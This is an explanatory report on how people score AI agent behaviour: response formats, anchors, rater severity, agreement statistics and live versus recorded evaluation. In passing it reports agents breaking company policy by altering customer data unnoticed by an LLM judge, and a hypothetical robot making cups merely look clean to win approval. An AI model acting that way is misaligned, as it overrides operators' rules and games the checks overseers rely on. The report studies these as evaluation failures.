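# Rating scales and inter-rater variability in human evaluation of AI agent behaviour

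## What a human score of an agent measures

In human evaluation of AI agents, people watch or read what an agent did and score it. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a game, a computer, a conversation or a robot body, to carry out a task. Developers use the scores to compare agents, decide whether one is good enough to release, look for misbehaviour and train new models. Raters often disagree, and their disagreement can hide or exaggerate a difference between two agents, or make one appear where none exists. Most methods for dealing with this disagreement come from psychology and medicine, where researchers have relied on human judges for much longer.

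In this report, a *task* is what the agent has to do, and an *episode* is one attempt by one agent at one task, live or recorded. A *rater* is a person who scores episodes. Raters may be crowdworkers (people hired through an online platform for short paid jobs), trained annotators or experts. A *score* is whatever the rater records, whether a pass or fail or a number on a scale.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a typical case. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games by following written instructions. "Craft a stone axe" is a task, and one attempt at it is an episode. Five raters independently watch the video of an episode and judge whether the agent succeeded. Their five ratings make the verdict on that episode more reliable but add no information about how the agent does on others.

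### Why people do the scoring

A program costs less than a person and gives the same answer every time, so a developer who can write an automatic test usually should. The SIMA Team wrote automatic tests where they could. In research environments that expose their internal state, code checks whether the agent completed the task, such as lifting a cube. That state is mostly unavailable in commercial games, so the team wrote programs that read the text on the screen. They used human raters for tasks where neither kind of test was easy to write. Human rating predates today's agents. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), raters marked each episode as successful or unsuccessful and, for the successes, marked when success first occurred.

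Some work cannot be tested automatically. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 freelance projects, in fields from architecture to animation, each with the files that a human professional had produced. Raters compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The team first tried detailed checklists for each project but found them inadequate, because a design could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards. A later round of results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, includes a bathroom redesign for which GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator. A judge had to open the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed to see that it was untextured and malformed.

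Leaving hard-to-grade tasks out of an evaluation distorts it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, name the preference for easily graded tasks as one reason why scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) differ from what AI can do in real jobs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, says that human judges capture broader context, but it lists cost, fatigue and disagreement as drawbacks of using them.

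### Validity and reliability

A score is *valid* if it measures what the study set out to measure, and *reliable* if repeating the measurement would give the same score. Statisticians define reliability more exactly as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between episodes rather than from raters or error, so it depends on the episodes as well as the raters. If ten episodes are all about equally good, small errors by careful raters account for most of the variation, and reliability is low even though the raters nearly agree.

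High reliability is not evidence of validity. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran customer-service agents through 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail requests, and scored them with an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater. When the judge scored the same episode twice, it returned the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's own check of the final database in only 56.2% of episodes. This mismatch does not by itself show that the judge was wrong, because the judge reads the conversation while the benchmark checks the data. The human labels are stronger evidence against the judge. Two annotators labelled 120 episodes, and in 11 of them the agent had changed a customer's data when company policy forbade it. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on what information Im gave it. In one such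 episode, the agent cancelled a reservation that it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely.

Raters can all make the same mistake. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that makes a cup appear clean without cleaning it, and a panel of raters watching the video might pass it unanimously. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that this kind of agreement shows only that the raters share a distorted view. The tasks can also be flawed, which better raters would not fix. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks.

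The instructions given to raters also determine what a score means. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), which evaluated SIMA 2's predecessor, used judges who had each played the game for at least 16 hours, and told them to fail any episode in which the agent did something irrelevant first, even if it then completed the task. The rule is sensible for measuring whether an agent follows instructions directly, but a reader who takes the resulting figure for a plain completion rate will underestimate the agent, however reliable the judges were.

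METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured both kinds of problem in one study. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide what code enters an open-source project, to review 296 code changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores code with automatic tests. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, which is a validity gap if a pass is taken to mean that the code is ready to use.

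METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the same projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. This was not an exact repeat of the original review, because the issues were old and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. Still, they judged these changes to be on average about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the inconsistency seems to be about the threshold for acceptance. METR corrected for it by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. The 24-point gap already includes this correction. The correction is right only if maintainers reject good code from agents as often as they reject good code from people, and never accept bad code. Because the 68% is based on only 47 changes, it is also uncertain by roughly 13 points either way, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

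Many published studies do not report enough for a reader to check reliability. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, and 26 of them reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so the proportion for the whole field may well be different.

### Three raters and three episodes

Suppose that three raters each score the same three episodes from 1 to 10.

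| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 8 | 6 | 3 | 5.67 |
| Rater B | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3.67 |
| Rater C | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Episode's mean | 6.33 | 5.67 | 2.67 | 4.89 |

B's score is always exactly two points below A's. This tendency to score lower than other raters on the same episodes is called *severity*, and its opposite is *leniency*. A and B still have perfect *consistency*, which means that they put the episodes in the same order with the same distances between them, whatever general level each of them scores at. They have no *absolute agreement*, which would require them to give the same episode the same score.

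Adding two points to each of B's scores reproduces A's exactly, but no fixed correction does the same for C, who, unlike A, prefers episode 2 to episode 1. The average gaps don't show this. C's mean is close to A's, and C's individual scores differ from A's by 1.67 points on average, compared with 2 points for B, so anyone who looked only at these gaps would pick out B as the odd one.

### The model behind a score

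Statisticians describe such a table by splitting each score into parts:

**score = overall mean + episode effect + rater effect + remainder**

In symbols, for the score *y* that rater *j* gives to episode *i*:

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here μ is the mean of all the scores, *a*ᵢ is how far episode *i* lies above or below that mean, *b*ⱼ is how far rater *j* lies above or below it, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is the remainder. A severe rater has a negative *b*. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, use this model for studies in which the same raters each score everything once.

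A gave episode 1 an 8. A's expected score is 7.11, the sum of the overall mean (4.89), the episode effect (6.33 − 4.89 = 1.44) and A's effect (5.67 − 4.89 = 0.78), so the remainder is 0.89. B's effect is −1.22, which gives an expected score of 5.11. B gave a 6, so B's remainder is also 0.89. A and B have identical remainders on all three episodes because they differ only in severity. C's remainder on episode 1 is −1.78. The remainders depend on which raters are in the study, and without C, A's and B's would all be zero.

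C may have given episode 1 only a 5 because C looked away when the agent succeeded. Or C may have seen the agent damage something along the way and counted it as a fault, while A and B cared only about the outcome. Carelessness and a real difference of opinion would leave the same −1.78 in the data. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, a standard paper on the reliability of raters, write them as separate terms. Their "interaction" is a judge's departure from his or her usual tendencies on a particular case, and their "error" is random. They point out that with one rating per judge and case, nobody can estimate the two separately. Mondal and colleagues leave the interaction out of their model for this reason.

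The remedy is to have raters score some episodes a second time, preferably after they have forgotten their first scores. If C keeps giving a 5, opinion is the likelier explanation. The problem is worse in a study where different people score each episode, because rater severity can't be separated from the remainder either.

### What the decision requires

Whether B's severity does any harm depends on what somebody will do with the scores.

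Consistency between raters is enough for choosing the better of two agents, provided that every rater scores both. If B scores both agents two points lower than A does, the difference between the agents stays the same. Shrout and Fleiss note that when a researcher compares groups separately for each judge and then pools the differences, the judges' general levels drop out. But if A scores one agent's episodes and B scores the other's, two identical agents come out two points apart. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on having language models rate language learners' responses, similarly distinguishes relative error, which includes whatever changes the order of the responses, from absolute error, which also includes whatever moves all the scores up or down.

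Certifying that an agent reaches a fixed level requires absolute agreement. If the pass mark in the table is 6, A passes episodes 1 and 2, B passes only episode 1, and C passes only episode 2. B and C report the same pass rate but disagree about which episode passes. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same distinction for photographs, where picking the highest- and lowest-rated faces requires consistency but picking every face above a set score requires absolute agreement.

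The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older agents. The judge ranked agents almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human raters, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. Such a judge can track which agent is ahead, but its success rates would badly mislead a company deciding whether to hand over real projects. A high rank also does not imply adequate performance. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

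Statisticians have disagreed about whether consistency between raters counts as reliability. In the 1970s, John Bartko argued that it never does. Shrout and Fleiss rejected this as unwarranted and potentially misleading, since a constant difference between judges doesn't affect many analyses. Their argument is stronger when one fixed panel scores everything and only comparisons matter, but Bartko's stricter rule is safer for certification.

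When misbehaviour is rare, how reliably raters catch it is a more useful measure than how often they agree. If one episode in a hundred contains a forbidden action, a rater who passes every episode will still agree with a perfect rater on the other 99. It helps to ask raters about misbehaviour directly, as Im did by having annotators answer separate questions about whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy and whether it was right to change the data.

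Scores can also help train agents. The SIMA Team used human judgements to calibrate reward models, which automatically score an agent's behaviour to guide its learning. Raters' random errors tend to cancel out over many episodes, but errors that raters share do not, and the agent learns from them. If raters accept cups that only look clean, they will reward a robot for making cups look clean. Differences in severity can also mislead training when each rater scores different episodes, because a lenient rater may give a mediocre episode a higher score than a severe rater gives a good one. The SIMA Team collected side-by-side comparisons as well as pass-or-fail ratings. In a comparison, the same person judges both episodes, so that rater's severity applies equally to each.

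## Choosing the question and the scale

Before raters watch any episodes, researchers must decide what to ask them and what form the answers will take. A rater might judge whether an episode succeeded or failed, assign it a labelled category, rate how much they agree with a statement, give a number, or choose between two episodes. These formats differ in how much information they record and how long they take, and later analysis cannot recover information that the format did not record.

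### The main response formats

A verdict of success or failure records whether an episode reached a threshold. It is quick to give, and it suits decisions that are themselves yes or no and tasks with a clear end state, such as crafting a stone axe. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people labelled one- or two-second clips of simulated robots as good or bad, at about 14 clips a minute. The verdict does not record how far the episode was from the threshold, which is why acceptance rates alone made the human-written code in METR's study look worse than the maintainers thought it was. Raters can also find the format frustrating. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?* (Popp, Keck and colleagues), five people judged texts by answering yes, no or don't know, and two of them asked for an answer in between, such as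 "partly true".

Labelled categories, such as very bad, bad, ok, good and very good, record an order but not how far apart the categories are. An analyst who codes them from 1 to 5 and averages the codes is therefore assuming that the step from bad to ok equals the step from good to very good. The categories work best when each label describes something a rater can recognise, for instance "did not start", "finished part of the task" and "finished". Adding categories does not necessarily make rating slower. In Popp and colleagues' study, people who gave five-point ratings took 26 minutes on average, and those who answered yes or no took 33, although with five people in each group the difference may be due to chance.

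An agreement item, often called a Likert item, presents a statement such as "The agent followed the customer's instructions", and the rater marks one of five or seven points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each item takes only seconds once the rater has seen the episode. Agreement items suit questions about the rater's own experience, such as whether the agent was easy to work with. They work less well for judging what an agent did, because a middle mark may mean that the agent followed some of the instructions or that the rater could not tell. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

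A scale from 0 to 10, or a slider from 0 to 100, lets raters record small differences, which helps when a study will average the scores over many episodes. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), one group of crowdworkers scored a robot's demonstrations from 0 to 100 while another group judged how much progress the robot had made. However, raters may not agree on what a bare number means. One rater's 7 may be another's 5, and neither number describes what happened in the episode. Raters can pick a number quickly, but explaining it takes longer. In the largest study described below, crowdworkers who had to write a reason for each score took about a minute per score.

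Raters can compare two episodes and choose the better one, but they have to watch both. This method suits a decision between agents of similar quality, though it does not show whether either episode was good. Some studies also ask how strong the preference is. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people taught a robot to serve a drink by comparing pairs of its movements, and a model trained on graded answers predicted their further judgements better than one trained on a simpler choice.

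### One quality per question

The question "Did the agent finish the task quickly and safely?" has no right answer if the agent was quick but reckless. One rater fails it for the recklessness, another gives it half marks, and the study records a disagreement even though both saw the same thing. Separate questions about speed and safety would have shown that they agreed.

Splitting a question helps only if raters can tell the parts apart. Popp and colleagues asked participants about ten qualities, including readability, fluency, comprehensibility and understandability, and defined each one. Participants still described the criteria as circular and redundant. In interviews, 45% of them also reported trouble deciding whether a text was honest, partly because honesty depends on the author's intent, which the task gave them no way to know. A study that asks whether an agent was "deceptive" will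 have the same problem. Raters can more easily answer a question about something visible, such as whether the agent told the user that a step had failed.

Each added question also makes the rater's job harder. *R³L* (2026), a study of computer-generated 3D scenes, ran separate experiments on realism, functionality and instruction-following, with 30 crowdworkers in each, so that each rater judged only one quality. This design needs three times as many raters, and it cannot show whether a rater who found a scene realistic also found it functional.

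### Anchors

An anchor is a written description or example attached to a point on the scale so that different raters have the same idea of what a score means. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used anchors when they asked crowdworkers to score AI agents that role-play social situations. One scale, from −5 to 5, measured how far a conversation had changed the relationship between two characters. The instructions reserved 5 for a change as large as strangers becoming best friends, and −5 for a relationship so damaged that the two would never speak again. Workers were to give 0 or 1 if the characters merely reached an agreement. On another scale, for financial and material benefit, gaining a pizza was worth 1 point out of 5.

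Such examples correct the common mistake of using the end of the scale for anything clearly good or bad. But extreme anchors also leave much of the scale unused. Short conversations rarely turn strangers into best friends, and the workers' average relationship scores for the three models they rated lay between 0.96 and 1.86, so in practice they were using only a few points of the scale. Designers can avoid this by trying the anchors on a small sample of episodes and moving them closer together if the scores cluster.

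Anchors do not guarantee agreement. The workers agreed less about relationships than about any other quality when the researchers sorted the scores into five bands. The study had no group without anchors, so we can't tell whether agreement would have been worse without them. Zhou and colleagues also gave more detailed anchors, which described each range of the scale in words, to GPT-4, the language model they used as an automated judge. Its scores came no closer to the human ones and moved further away on some qualities, though people may respond differently to such anchors.

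### Crowdworkers scoring social agents

SOTOPIA is a text environment in which two agents, each with a character and a private goal, talk for up to 20 turns. In one scenario, a seller asks $100 for an antique chair. The buyer's goal is to pay $80, and the seller's is to get $90. Zhou and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers score 222 of these episodes. Both agents were language models in 180 of them, and at least one was a person in the other 42.

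Each worker scored both agents in an episode on seven qualities and wrote a reason for each of the 14 scores. This took around 15 minutes, and workers were paid $12.40 an hour. Two workers scored each episode, so the ratings cost roughly $6 per episode before fees and recruitment costs.

The researchers paid candidate raters to complete a trial episode and rejected those whose scores correlated poorly with the researchers' own. Two members of the team also read the candidates' written reasons for their scores. The team accepted 43 of 235 candidates. During the study, they inspected the quarter of each batch with the lowest agreement and had other qualified workers redo an episode if the reasons ignored the guidelines. A low score could stand if the reason was sensible, so the written reasons helped the team separate carelessness from a difference of opinion. Because of the screening, the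 agreement figures describe unusually well-matched raters, and an unscreened crowd would probably agree less.

All seven scales have 11 points, but the ranges differ. Believability, knowledge gained and goal completion run from 0 to 10. Relationship and financial benefit run from −5 to 5, so a negative score means a loss. Keeping secrets and obeying social rules run from −10 to 0, because the researchers treat good conduct as the baseline and only deduct points.

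To measure agreement, the researchers merged the 11 points of each scale into three, four or five bins of equal width. They then calculated a kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Quality | Range | Kappa, 3 bins | Kappa, 4 bins | Kappa, 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 0 to 10 | 0.451 | 0.368 | 0.200 |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.211 | 0.166 | 0.161 |
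| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | 0.417 | 0.356 | 0.368 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | 0.949 | 0.947 | 0.950 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | 0.837 | 0.775 | 0.746 |
| Financial benefit | −5 to 5 | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.714 |
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | 0.503 | 0.398 | 0.382 |
| Overall | | 0.595 | 0.535 | 0.503 |

The kappa they chose sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of bins, so it is easy to convert back into percentages. The overall kappa of 0.503 means two workers put an agent in the same bin, out of five, about 60% of the time. For believability, two workers agree 36% of the time, compared with 20% if they picked bins at random. With three bins, agreement on believability rises to 63%.

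Agreement on most of the qualities falls as the bins get narrower, even after the correction for chance. The workers broadly agreed on whether an agent was believable, but not on the finer distinctions an 11-point scale allows. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since workers had to judge both whether the agent behaved naturally and whether it stayed in character, and two workers could weigh these differently. The results do not show how the workers would have used a three-point scale, because they all rated on 11 points, which were merged into bins afterwards.

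The overall kappa is the plain average of the seven rows, three of which are very high, so it makes agreement look more even than it was. On secrets and social rules, agents rarely did anything wrong, and the workers' average scores for every model were between −0.7 and 0. Two people who give 0 to nearly everything will nearly always agree. For believability, relationship, knowledge and goal completion, where there was more to judge, the average kappa with five bins is only 0.28.

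The scale separated the agents even though agreement on single scores was low. The workers' average believability score was 7.63 for GPT-4, 6.80 for the older GPT-3.5 and 4.28 for Llama-2, an open model from Meta. The agents ranked in the same order on goal completion. Kappa counts two scores in neighbouring bins as a complete disagreement, just like two scores at opposite ends of the scale, but scores that are close still add useful information to an average. A fine scale can therefore be useful for comparing agents over many episodes even when an individual score of 6 means little.

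Zhou and colleagues also averaged the seven qualities into one overall score, on which GPT-4 beat Llama-2 by 2.81 to 1.48. Although the seven scales were weighted equally, about two-thirds of that gap comes from believability and goal completion, where the models' scores differed most. Raters agreed poorly on one of those two scales. Anyone who combines several scales should check how much each one contributes to differences in the overall score.

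The paper also reports a "pairwise agreement rate" of about 85% but does not explain how the researchers calculated it. It cannot be the share of scores that fell in the same bin, because the rate for relationship scores is 95%, while the kappa with three bins implies that the workers chose the same bin 47% of the time. The kappas are safer to use.

### How fine should the scale be?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared three scales in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students graded 150 short texts three times, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The texts came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, and included summaries, moral judgements and answers to questions. The researchers shuffled the order of the scales and the texts, and left about a week or more between sessions to make the students less likely to remember their earlier scores. Six language models graded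 the same texts.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), a reliability coefficient for numeric scores on which 1 is the maximum.

| Scale | Average of 12 people | Average of 6 models | People against models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

People and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale, overall and in four of the six benchmarks. For people alone, the scale seems to matter little, partly because the figures describe the average of 12 raters, which hides much of the individual error. Converted to a single rater, the figures are about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, and the gap between the scales is wider. Few agent studies can afford 12 raters per episode, so they should expect agreement closer to these lower values.

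The study varied the range of the numbers but left their fineness almost unchanged, because raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. Its results therefore don't show that 0–5 is better because it is coarser. Large ranges don't explain the results either, since 0–100 should then have done worst, and it came close to 0–5. The lower agreement at 0–10 came mostly from the six men, half the raters, whose ICC fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10 scale. The six women's ICC hardly moved, from 0.933 to 0.932. This looks more like the habits of a few people than a general defect of ten-point scales.

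Other evidence on the number of points is mixed. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on computer-generated language in which fine or continuous scales gave more consistent ratings than coarse ones, the opposite of what the merged bins in the crowdworker study might suggest. White and colleagues had one expert, who was also an author, train a simulated robot by rating its behaviour on scales with two to eight categories. The robot learned better with three to seven categories than with two or eight. They think that with too many categories a person can no longer attach a meaning to each. One expert and three runs per setting is weak evidence, but the explanation fits with the reason for using anchors, since raters can't be expected to know the difference between a 6 and a 7 if the scale's designer can't describe it.

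### Six methods on the same texts

Popp and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer institute in Germany, compared six methods of evaluation. Four language models each wrote 20 answers to a question about a web page, and the researchers picked the best and worst from each model. Twenty people then judged these eight texts in four groups of five. One group gave five-point ratings, another answered yes or no, and a third compared the texts in pairs. The fourth picked the best and worst from a set of four, a method called best–worst scaling. All 20 people also gave written comments and were interviewed.

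| Method | Average time (minutes) | Raters needed to compare four models | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 26 | 32 | €169 |
| Yes or no | 33 | 382 | €2,492 |
| Best–worst scaling | 38 | 285 | €2,179 |
| Pairwise comparison | 61 | 299 | €3,673 |

Projected costs are more than ten times lower for five-point ratings, but these projections are too uncertain to rely on. They depend mainly on the number of raters needed, which the researchers estimated from the size of the differences found by five people per method. Five people are too few to estimate this well, and another five might have led to very different projections.

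The times are more informative, though they also need careful interpretation. Pairwise comparison took longest overall because the researchers asked for all 28 possible pairs of the eight texts, but a study can use fewer pairs. Each comparison took about 2.2 minutes, against 3.3 minutes for each text in the rating group, perhaps because people saw the same texts repeatedly and began to skim. Three of the five found the work tedious.

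All four scoring methods ranked GPT-4 first and Mistral, a small open model, last. In between, pairwise comparison ranked Luminous above Llama-2, while the other three ranked Llama-2 higher. With groups this small, that difference could easily be chance. The methods also agreed fairly well about individual texts, although best–worst scaling differed from the others on comprehensibility. This is some reassurance that a large difference between agents will show up whichever method is used, but the study did not test whether any method would give the same result if repeated.

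The interviews were useful because participants often needed to ask what a question meant before they could answer it, despite several rounds of testing. They also seldom used the optional comment boxes unless a supervisor reminded them. Crowdworkers have nobody to ask, so a team that plans to use them could first sit with a few people as they score some episodes, then rewrite the questions that cause trouble.

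### Absolute ratings or comparisons

Researchers disagree about whether to ask people how good an episode is or which of two is better. One argument for comparisons is that raters don't have to maintain a consistent standard over time. To give scores consistently, a rater has to remember what they gave a 7 an hour ago, and their standard drifts. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) give this explanation in *Reward Learning with Trees* and cite earlier experiments in which people found relative judgements easier and varied less in making them, but they did not test the explanation themselves.

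*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) tested both methods on a small scale. Eight people judged image captions by rating and by comparing, and they agreed more when comparing. They were not significantly faster at it, since a comparison means reading about twice as much. Part of the gain in agreement may come from having fewer possible answers. Comparisons also still cancel out a rater's severity, and this advantage does not depend on memory.

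The case for ratings comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. When nobody can write a formula for the reward, researchers train a reward model on human judgements, and most have used comparisons. White and colleagues argue that a comparison contains too little information. It has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit, while a choice among five categories can carry up to 2.3 bits (log₂ 5). A person who prefers one clip to another also can't use a comparison to report that both are bad. An agent that learns only from comparisons may keep improving on poor behaviour without anyone knowing how far it still is from good behaviour.

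Their method, rating-based reinforcement learning, needs a way to connect categories with a continuous prediction of quality. The model predicts the quality of each clip and rescales the predictions to run from 0 to 1. It then divides this range into bands, one per category, so that the share of clips in each band matches the share that the person put in that category. The probability that the person will choose category *i* for a clip with predicted quality *R* is proportional to

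exp[−*k*(*R* − *B*ᵢ)(*R* − *B*ᵢ₊₁)]

where *B*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper edges of the band, and a larger *k* means a more consistent rater. The exponent is positive inside the band and negative outside it. Suppose there are two categories, bad and good, the boundary falls at 0.4, and *k* is 30. A clip with a predicted quality of 0.45 then has an 82% chance of the label "good", and a clip at 0.7 is almost certain to get it. Training adjusts the predictions until they fit the labels that the person gave. The boundaries also absorb some of a rater's severity, because a person who calls more clips bad gets a higher boundary.

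White and colleagues tested the method on 20 people, who each spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes making comparisons, in random order. Participants made 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. They found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, but had no overall preference between the two formats. Robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons on one of the two automatically scored tasks, and as well or better on the other.

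These results favour ratings over comparisons on speed and effort. They do not test the argument about information, because participants had only two categories to choose from, and a choice between good and bad carries at most one bit, as a comparison does. Ratings were faster per judgement but slightly slower per clip, since people making 8.7 comparisons a minute were watching more than 17 clips a minute. Most of the time goes into deciding when clips are this short, but a five-minute recording of an agent at work takes longer to watch than to judge, so comparing two unfamiliar episodes will take nearly twice as long as rating one.

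Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue for ratings with more categories. They object that the earlier method pulls every clip in a category towards the middle of its band, which erases differences between clips that got the same label. Their method uses only the order of the categories, so it doesn't assume that they are equally far apart. It draws one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted quality, and trains the model to reduce the mean squared error between the ranks and the labels. If the labels are bad (0), neutral (1) and good (2), and the model ranks the neutral clip lowest and the bad clip in the middle, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.67.

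In their user study, eight people rated clips of one or two simulated robots, 100 clips per robot, and chose how many categories to use. They used between 4 and 12, and some used a category for only one clip. If people choose such different scales when free to do so, some will probably find a single imposed scale too coarse and others too fine. Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they found rating easy. We can't tell from this study whether rating is easier than making comparisons, because no one made comparisons.

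Kharyal and colleagues compared the formats in simulation, where a program supplied the judgements. In three of six tasks, their method learned faster than every alternative, including three that used comparisons, and in four it reached a higher final performance. Each method received the same number of judgements, so a person supplying them would have watched twice as many clips for the comparisons. But the program had a perfect memory and a fixed standard, and the main argument for comparisons is that people have neither. Kharyal and colleagues cite research showing that people shift their standards over time.

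Reports that comparisons exhaust people often come from studies in which participants were asked to compare every possible pair. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for *n* items, so the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of items. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot and had 153 comparisons to make. They completed about 41 within the 30-minute limit that the researchers had set to prevent extreme fatigue. A study rarely needs all the pairs, and a later section explains how to rank agents from only some of them.

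The two formats also work well together. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines them to find the best items in a large set. Ratings can be cheaper and easier to collect, while comparisons are better for ranking the leading candidates once those are known. A developer with 20 versions of an agent could use ratings to drop the weak ones and spend the rest of the budget comparing the top three or four.

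Certifying an agent requires a standard, which comparisons between agents don't provide. Ratings with clear anchors are the obvious choice. The other option is to compare every episode with the same fixed reference, as the Remote Labor Index does when it compares an agent's files with a human professional's. The rater still compares two pieces of work, and the professional's work serves as the standard.

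## Showing the behaviour and selecting the raters

Once researchers have a question and a scale, they must decide what raters will see and who the raters will be. Either decision can make two equally good agents look different or hide a real difference between agents.

### Live interaction or recordings

In a live evaluation, the rater gives the agent instructions or talks to it, then scores what it did. In a recorded evaluation, raters score the agent's work later from a video or transcript. Live evaluation is closer to ordinary use because people rephrase requests, add conditions and react to how the agent speaks to them.

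Komoravolu and Mrini (2025), in *Agent-Testing Agent*, compared live human testing with an automated tester on two agents, a travel planner and a writer of Wikipedia-style articles. Ten professional annotators each invented three users per agent, each with an attitude and a goal, then chatted with the agent as each user and rated the result. Five of the ten complained about the travel planner's tone, which the automated tester missed. But the human round took ten days, including scheduling, and the automated one took 20 to 30 minutes.

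The annotators also tested different things. Seven reported that the travel planner lost track of earlier details or contradicted itself, while only one complained that it was slow. The other nine may have had faster conversations or minded the wait less. When each conversation has only one rater, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a difficult conversation or a severe rater.

People also adapt their requests to the agent. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team noticed this in live tests in the Playhouse, a simulated house where people give an agent instructions or ask it questions (*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, 2022). People gave somewhat easier instructions to weaker agents, which made those agents look better than they were.

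Suppose a strong agent succeeds at 80% of easy instructions and 50% of hard ones, and a weak agent at 70% and 30%. If each agent gets an even mix of easy and hard instructions, they score 65% and 50%. If people instead give the weak agent easy instructions four times out of five, it scores 62%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 3.

Live testing was also slow. Each session lasted five minutes, and the team ran about 2,200 sessions per agent, or more than 180 hours of play for each one.

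### The Standardised Test Suite

The team's alternative was the Standardised Test Suite, which puts every agent in the same situations and has people rate the recordings. To build it, the researchers searched a month of recorded games between two people that they had not used for training. They chose 160 scenarios, ten in each of 16 categories such as lifting objects or answering yes-or-no questions. Every category included some easy scenarios so that researchers could also use the test to compare weak agents.

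Each test begins with a replay. The agent sees what the original human player saw and has to take the same actions, so every agent reaches the same point with the same history. The agent then takes over for a fixed time, and the software records this continuation.

In one scenario, the instruction is to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". A successful agent picks up the pillow and touches the correct candle with it. One unsuccessful agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a nearby cushion.

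Each agent continues each scenario ten times, which gives 1,600 recordings per agent. The repetitions are needed because an agent chooses its actions partly at random, so it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

Annotators can skip back and forth through each video. They place one marker at the first moment of success or failure, whichever comes earlier, so an agent that makes a mistake and then recovers still fails. An agent's score is the percentage of continuations marked as successes.

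Rating an agent this way took less than a sixth of the human hours that live evaluation needed. With 25% fewer annotators, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many agents per month. It could also test agents too slow to respond to a person in real time, including its best agent.

The suite ranked agents much as live evaluation did, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Two automatic measures correlated less well with it, at 0.64 for scripted tasks with programmed success tests and 0.46 for a measure of how well the agent predicted human players' actions. The p-values for these two correlations imply that the comparison included only about 19 agents. If the 0.81 comes from the same agents, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.55 and 0.92.

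The team also measured the annotators' accuracy on reference episodes, for which it already knew the correct verdict. The annotators' *balanced accuracy* was close to 90%. This is the average of the share of real successes that annotators pass and the share of real failures that they fail, so someone who fails every episode gets 50%, however many failures the set contains.

The team concludes that rating errors add little variance to the results, but they also make agents look more alike. If annotators are right about 90% of successes and 90% of failures, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time will score 58% on average and one that succeeds 40% of the time will score 42%, so a true gap of 20 points will appear as 16.

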